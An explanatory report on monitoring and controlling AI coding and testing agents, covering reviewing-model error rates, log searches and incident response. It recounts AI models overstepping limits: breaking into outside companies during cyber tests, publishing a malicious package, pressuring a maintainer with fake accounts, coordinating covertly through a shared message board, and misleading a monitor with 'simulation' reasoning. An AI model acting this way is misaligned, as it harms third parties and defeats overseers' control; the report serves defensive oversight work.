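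Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model's decisions, and Railway's account supports him on the token and the immediate deletion. Railway later recovered PocketOS's data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that the recovery period now also covers deletions made through its API, so customers have 48 hours to reverse a deletion by an agent or a script.

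## Using a second AI model to judge each action

A rule against deleting storage volumes might have saved PocketOS's database, but it would also stop an agent from deleting test volumes that a developer wants gone. Rules can match commands, amounts and names, but they can't establish whether the developer wanted a particular volume deleted. A command's effect can also depend on where it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command for rebuilding a program, which deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another project with a different build file.

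A second AI model, the reviewing model, can compare each of an agent's actions with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A rule that lets the agent cancel jobs would allow this, but a reviewing model can block it because the user never named that job, which might belong to somebody else.

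### Live blocking and later review

A live reviewer can stop a tool call before it runs, but it needs to be quick because the agent has to wait for its answer. An offline monitor reads the transcript afterwards, so it can only flag problems, but it can take longer and examine the whole run. It might detect that an agent paid the same buyer twelve refunds of $90, each within the retailer's limit, though somebody would then have to recover the money.

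OpenAI has used an offline monitor on its own coding agents. In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, according to IT Brief Australia. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately. But employees probably report the most obvious cases, so this doesn't show how many subtle ones the monitor missed.

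Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored its model evaluations mainly by reviewing transcripts afterward, and often checked only a sample. The company has since added a live monitor, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

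### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a reviewing model answers Claude Code's permission prompts in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, it is the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The harness still applies its permission rules first, but auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. The reviewing model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

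The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. It checks the proposed call against more than 20 kinds of forbidden action, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. Customers can add their own rules and list the systems they trust.

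The review has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it would block the call, the second stage looks at the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

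When the reviewing model refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or ends the run if no user is present. The reviewing model also checks the task when an agent hands work to a subagent. Without that check, the subagent's reviewer would treat the parent agent's instruction as a request from the user.

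### Codex's auto-review

Codex's auto-review judges only the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and went ahead without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

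The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can use read-only actions to look up missing facts, but rarely does.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user who disagrees can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer can deny it again.

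### How many errors to expect

Both companies have published error rates, but they come from different kinds of test.

| Product | Test set | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what staff wanted | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
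| Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | Denied 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial prompt injection attacks | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for the retailer because it comes from real agents exceeding their authority, but it is also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, and for a random sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This sample wasn't random, since it contained only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

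Auto-review's 0.7% miss rate covers three types of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues also included destructive deletions and data tampering, it rose to 9.8%. They attribute most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to deny.

The number of errors depends on how often agents attempt something harmful, which will vary between fleets. The table applies auto mode's 17% and 0.4% to 10,000 actions, under three assumptions about how many are harmful.

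| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Missed | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

If the retailer's agents took 10,000 actions a day and ten were harmful, auto mode would let through about 12 harmful actions a week and block about 280 harmless ones. Most wrong blocks do little harm because the agent usually finds another way, but anyone investigating every block would find only about one in six justified.

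For auto-review, a 0.9% denial rate on 720 reviewed actions gives six or seven wrong denials, about as many as the seven denials in OpenAI's example. Staff might therefore have approved most of those actions themselves, though they might sometimes have been wrong to. If ten harmful actions crossed the edge of the sandbox, auto-review would miss about one. These figures don't show that auto-review is better than auto mode, because OpenAI measured auto-review's miss rate on artificial cases and the calculation leaves out any harm done inside the sandbox.

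### Comparisons with human approval and with no review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approvers. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

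These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with live customer data. The study is good evidence that tired or indifferent approvers miss a lot, but a head of engineering asked to approve one database deletion would probably do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The difference was larger for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time under full access and 5.83% with auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so some of that improvement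 may come from the sandbox rather than the review. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic gave the reviewing model more context, such as whether a code repository was public, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

### When nobody has stated the limits

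An independent test produced far higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Many of the requests were vague about their limits. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit, and the reviewing model approves deleting a colleague's files.

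The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewing models judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
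| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor earlier tool results. The reviewing models could hardly have applied limits they hadn't been given, so the high miss rates reflect poor instructions as much as poor judgement. But the retailer's staff will also write vague requests, and under auto mode's own policy, a target the agent has guessed is unauthorised.

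Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better reviewers, but in Yang and colleagues' test, a stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. In a separate set of 224 harmless actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. A stronger model may detect dangerous commands more often, but it still can't determine whose files the user meant.

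The reviewing models were also inconsistent. Across three rounds, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions, so the action log should include each decision and its reason.

When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The retailer could take such limits from the authority field in its register. A limit such as "Refund only the verified buyer, and no more than $100" would help both the refund agent and its reviewer.

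Even a clear limit doesn't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated container and shows the reviewing model which files changed and which connections the command attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In tests where the command's text didn't reveal the harm, Caper allowed harmful outcomes in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It blocked 1% of the harmless counterparts to those tasks. Caper can undo only what happens inside the container, so it couldn't try out a refund or an email this way.

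### Tests on the companies' own incidents

Anthropic has tested its monitors on three incidents in which Claude models, running without the usual safeguards, broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reports that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but gives no detection rate. The table shows the results for monitors that Anthropic had not built for this purpose.

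| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% | Would have denied 55% |
| Offline monitor that reads reasoning | Probably missed it, flagging about 1% of actions | Flagged it | Flagged it, with about 50% of actions during the attack |

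The cyber classifiers are filters that block hacking in general. They reacted to the opening instructions, which described an attack exercise, and also flagged more than 40% of the turns when given only the actions. They would be of little use for telling authorised security testing from unauthorised hacking. Anthropic leaves them out of its cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have caught two of the three incidents. It may have missed the third, which involved the research model, because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. In a few re-runs that started from the point where auto mode blocked an action, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking its target. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, which auto mode also blocked. Anthropic believes auto mode would have broadly stopped Mythos 5, but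 says it didn't test enough to know how often the model would have got past a block.

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%.

OpenAI carried out a similar test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, according to OpenAI's technical report. The report doesn't give the number of runs, the exact share of dangerous actions flagged or the rate of false alarms.

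All these tests are retrospective, and the companies ran them on their own products. Anthropic's tests cover only six runs, four of them from the Opus 4.7 incident. Anthropic also designed its new live monitors after learning of the first incidents, so it already knew what they had to catch. Testing a monitor on a recording can show that it would have flagged an action, but not what the agent would have done next or whether anyone would have responded to the alert. The results make a reasonable case for turning these monitors on, but they aren't enough to estimate what share of future incidents the monitors would catch.

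### Whether the monitor should read the agent's reasoning

An agent's reasoning can reveal a plan before any of its actions look suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring monitorability* reports that access to an agent's reasoning made a weaker monitoring model more effective. The Hugging Face incident offers some support. The models had written openly about trying to deceive the software that graded them, and OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

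Anthropic's research-model incident also supports letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning. The offline monitor flagged that run only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm it had caused, and the tool calls and their results were not enough to trigger the flag on their own.

But an agent that gives itself a bad justification may also convince the monitor, as Mythos 5 did. For this reason, Anthropic designed the monitor in auto mode to ignore the agent's explanations. When Anthropic included them with the tool results, the monitor did worse on actions where an agent had gone too far. Arike, Moreno and colleagues, in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, also found that monitors often perform better with less information.

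Tool results can contain planted instructions, but also facts that the reviewer needs. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of nine models, showing them to the reviewer didn't reduce misses overall when the user's limits were unstated. When the limits were explicit, it cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Extra information seems to help most when the reviewer has a clear rule to apply.

An organisation could use both approaches, with a live reviewer that sees only requests and actions and an offline monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic describes the two as complementary, since the first can catch a harmful action with an innocent explanation and the second can catch a harmful plan behind innocent-looking actions. The offline monitor could also judge each transcript a second time with the reasoning removed. That would roughly double its cost, but in the Mythos 5 case the alarm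 came from the second reading.

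## Searching the records for actions beyond authority

A monitor can't flag actions an agent took before monitoring began, so somebody has to search the old logs to find them. The best-documented search of this kind is Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, which found four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret, the flag. The company Irregular built the exercises behind all four incidents, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The models should have had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open.

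### From three incidents to four

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. According to Anthropic's July account, the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On the first day, Anthropic found runs in which Claude might actually have reached it, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it began notifying the affected organisations.

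The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Anthropic used to check only a sample of runs, which could easily have missed these incidents, since a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not detected the activity, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The search was prompted by another company's disclosure, not by a complaint. If one of the retailer's agents got into a supplier's system, the retailer couldn't count on the supplier to notice.

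In August, Anthropic staff were assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was going to review the incidents. They came across a set of transcripts that the July search had missed, from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the company had relied on an "agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In such a search, an AI agent usually decides where to look, whereas a simple scan applies the same test to every record.

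| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Got administrator access to an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name, and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
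| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package and used credentials stolen from a security company's scanner | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company whose system was near its assigned target on the network | It recognised that the company was real |

The January run might have done no harm if the model had been able to quit. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, determined that the exercise was now impossible and tried to end it. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to quit seven more times before the run ended.

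### How the two-stage search worked

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training exercises, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. Matching text takes little computation, while having a model read every transcript would have meant about 52 times as much reading.

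The search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. That is one run for every 1.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it started the wider search, so The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), gets the order wrong. Finding the incidents again was a useful but weak test of the search. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it chose what to search for.

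The Next Web points out that under reporting laws, the duty to report an incident begins when the company learns of it, so a company that takes seven months to find an incident can report it seven months after it happened without breaking the law.

The result also doesn't rule out milder cases. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox. These are worth finding too, because another agent that encounters the same gap might exploit it further.

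### What the search could have missed

A transcript reaches the second stage only if the first stage finds at least one of the signs it searches for. Searching for signs of internet access is a sensible way to find break-ins at other organisations, but it would miss an agent that deleted a colleague's files on an internal network.

Searches for internet access are also little help when every run has it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) says that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure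 the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. A search for internet access would probably have flagged all 43 runs, and someone would still have had to find the nine with unsanctioned actions.

The retailer would need a different first stage for each limit on its refund agent. A search for refunds above $100 would find the jacket refund, but not an $80 refund to the wrong person. To find that one, the retailer could compare each refund's recipient with the buyer on the order, if the log contains both.

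A search also covers only the records that somebody knows to include. In July, Anthropic missed the fourth incident because the transcript wasn't among the 141,006 runs it searched, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. On 30 July the company dated its earliest incidents to April, but the first had happened about three months before that. The retailer could similarly miss an agent that isn't in its register, or the half of a ticket's history that its helpdesk company holds. It could reduce the risk by checking, before the search, that every agent in the register has a log for the whole period.

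Those records must also still exist. The January transcript was at least six months old by August. If Anthropic had deleted it after 30 to 90 days, the retention period AWS suggests for operational logs, no search could have found the incident.

Similar caution applies to other organisations' searches. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. The gap in Anthropic's search was also in its first scan.

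Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done, so the addresses were in the transcripts for the first stage to match. Future investigators may not have this advantage. If an agent could edit its own log, it could remove the signs that a search depends on. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and argued that organisations should treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security.

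### Judging authority when the prompt sets no limits

When Anthropic judged these runs, it had no clear statement of what the models were authorized to do. All four prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but none stated which systems were part of the exercise or limited where Claude could look for the flag.

The break-ins were clearly unauthorised, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have given permission to attack somebody else's systems. The smaller steps are harder to judge. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the malicious package at about its 1,400th. In between, it tried many email providers and looked for a phone number and the money to pay for one. A reviewer with only the prompt would have trouble deciding which of these steps first went beyond the model's authority.

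In August, Anthropic began asking outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". In these tests, that claim was false. The instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open, so with it in the prompt, the reviewer could have identified the 30th action as a violation. The false claim probably also made matters worse, because it gave the models a reason to think that the real systems they found were simulated.

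Anthropic also wants testers to state the permitted targets, actions and networks in every prompt and to give the monitor the same limits. Testers should check that each exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other systems when it can't. The research model did so after the test environment automatically shut down its target, and the early Opus 4.6 did so after disabling its own target.

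To find out what might have stopped Opus 4.7, Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript after adding different pieces of information, and reported how often it still acted on the real company's system.

| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
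| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model's reasoning already described the company as real. The model had treated the company as part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and the name matched. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, the model answered yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

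Stating limits doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow them. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. These replays began when the model was already close to a harmful action, so limits included in the prompt from the start might work better. But the original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and a single sentence at the start of the prompt may not remain effective for that long.

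A written limit helps a reviewer searching the logs even if the agent ignores it. The reviewer needs the version in force on the date of the action. If the retailer has since raised the limit, an old refund that exceeded the limit at the time could look authorised.

### Why Anthropic revised its July account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how reliably the models act as their developers intend). It considered the models "arguably reasonably" mistaken because they had been told they were offline and, in their written reasoning, mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

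By September it had changed its mind, and attributed the models' behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

One reason for the change was an experiment with the tool results from the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed each result on its own to a separate instance of the same model, and these instances judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of its actions' results that way.

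Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, this edit made it acknowledge that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. This suggests that believing everything was simulated was not its only reason for going ahead. It reliably abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

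The July account also presented it as somewhat reassuring that the research model stopped when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It may have stopped by luck the first time, which is hard to tell from a single transcript.

The new account has its own weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results and couldn't check all of them by hand. Attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that the models' statements differed from what they represented internally. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, although its conclusion is less flattering than before. A day after publication, the company corrected its account of the research model, which had tried to get into several neighbouring systems but succeeded with only one.

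An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and assume too quickly that a model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone doesn't establish misalignment. In most published cases where researchers looked further into worrying behaviour, they found a benign explanation.

An investigator therefore has to test an agent's stated reasons before relying on them. The true reason matters mainly for deciding what to fix. If the models had made an honest mistake, closing the internet connection and writing better prompts might have been enough. But if they tend to explain away inconvenient evidence, they may do so in other tasks too, and the developer also has to change the training.

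### METR's independent investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November.

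METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. On 5 December, its front page featured its investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI and other work on Anthropic, but no report on Anthropic's four incidents. The delay isn't necessarily a bad sign, since METR had estimated that a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and see complete transcripts.

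It is also unclear how much evidence METR will be able to publish, because Anthropic's description of the agreement on the incidents covers what METR may see but not what it may publish. In a different study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

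METR's involvement has already been useful, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing records for METR. METR could also check whether any other sets are missing. For now, the finding that there was no fifth incident of similar severity is based only on Anthropic's own search.

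## From the first alert to shutdown

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, but OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff investigated the alert and let the agents continue. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 records when staff noticed each problem and what they did about it.

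The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Auto-review was not in use, though later experiments indicated that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. Some began using it as a message board to leave notes for each other.

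According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes, so the account of the response is mostly OpenAI's, although outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings.

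### The warnings before the intrusion

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
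| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage that the agents had caused by overloading Artifactory | Took the service offline, kept its storage, revoked agents' credentials and started a rebuild |
| 7 July | | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | The report mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The report mentions no alert |
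| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert flagged unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Matching credentials linked the two investigations | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running |

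The June investigation came close to finding the problem. Agents had created two administrator accounts on Artifactory the day before the alert, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention responders finding an unauthorised account until 5 July. A list of recently created administrator accounts would probably have shown both on 27 June. Checking such a list would also be a sensible first step for the retailer, in every system a suspect agent has used.

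OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the run continue. They may have considered network scanning normal in a hacking test, but the test was supposed to involve attacks on an assigned target, and Artifactory wasn't it. Pausing the run would have wasted some computing time and delayed a test result, both minor compared with the harm of a break-in.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is a stronger claim. Stopping the June run alone would probably not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched after 7 July.

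In early July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and repaired the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI believed this had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but two days later the agents rebuilt the message board by a different method. The repair had not changed the agents' tendency to look for ways out and to help each other find them. An earlier response would have had to address that tendency or keep the tests shut down until the isolation was much stronger.

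The next alert came on 19 July, about six days after the intrusion ended. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring was inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the test.

### Why the response was slow

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for Artifactory. The agents needed it to download packages, but they could also use it to post messages without exploiting any flaw. As with the retailer's shared finance account, the account name in the logs didn't show which agent had acted, and responders couldn't revoke one run's access without cutting off the others.

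After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. But the new message board didn't require a login, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Removing the credential therefore didn't stop the messages or make them easier to trace. Separate identities help only if the service also rejects requests without one.

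A team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call staff found it in June. Yet OpenAI writes that when it repaired Artifactory in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. Axios reports that OpenAI cleared the board during the repair. Both accounts could be true if staff removed the files without telling those leaders what the files were for.

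Notes between agents don't look much like a security incident. OpenAI trains its models to work together, and the first note was only a request for a missing file. The company acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. At the retailer, a clerk might similarly notice the refund agent leaving messages for another agent in customers' order histories. The clerk needs to know whom to tell about it, even if no money is missing.

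Responders also lacked a quick way to stop one kind of run everywhere. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and they began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created another administrator account. Responders spent some of that time investigating, because the alert had not identified ExploitGym as the source. But OpenAI said in its August report that it was still developing a tool to find and halt runs across the company by workload, agent or type of test.

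All three alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI doesn't say whether this slowed its response, but an organisation that runs agents at weekends also needs somebody available then who is allowed to stop them.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security data and pick out signals that deserve attention. It detected the intrusion from several of these signals together, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The intrusion had begun the previous Saturday, so detection probably took at least two days.

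Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents took hours instead of days to reconstruct the sequence of events and list the credentials involved. Hugging Face first tried commercial providers' models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. This also kept the log, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

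Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. If the retailer doesn't have the hardware or staff to run one, it could ask its security supplier in advance what the supplier would use. Otherwise, a company that planned to investigate with the hosted model that powers its agents could discover the restriction during an emergency.

The log showed what the attacker had done, but Hugging Face still didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it. OpenAI's enquiry on 17 July didn't help, because it came from OpenAI as a customer whose data might be affected. The Decoder, citing Reuters and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, reports that the companies didn't communicate until around 20 July. The 17 July enquiry may not have reached the people investigating.

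On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files they had saved from an account at an outside storage service, where the agents had kept data. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two after detecting that an attacker had taken them.

This was a strong clue but not proof, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service, which made a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

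### What it takes to stop a fleet

Responders first have to stop the current runs and prevent new ones. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs, blocked the test from starting again and removed it from the list of available tests. It also shut down six pods (small units of running software) that the agents had created. Pods can keep running after the agent that created them has stopped.

Stopping the models themselves took longer because other work was using them. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked the model files, and staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. This checkpoint had little traffic, and the earlier search had missed it. With a register of every checkpoint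 and where it was running, staff might have found it sooner.

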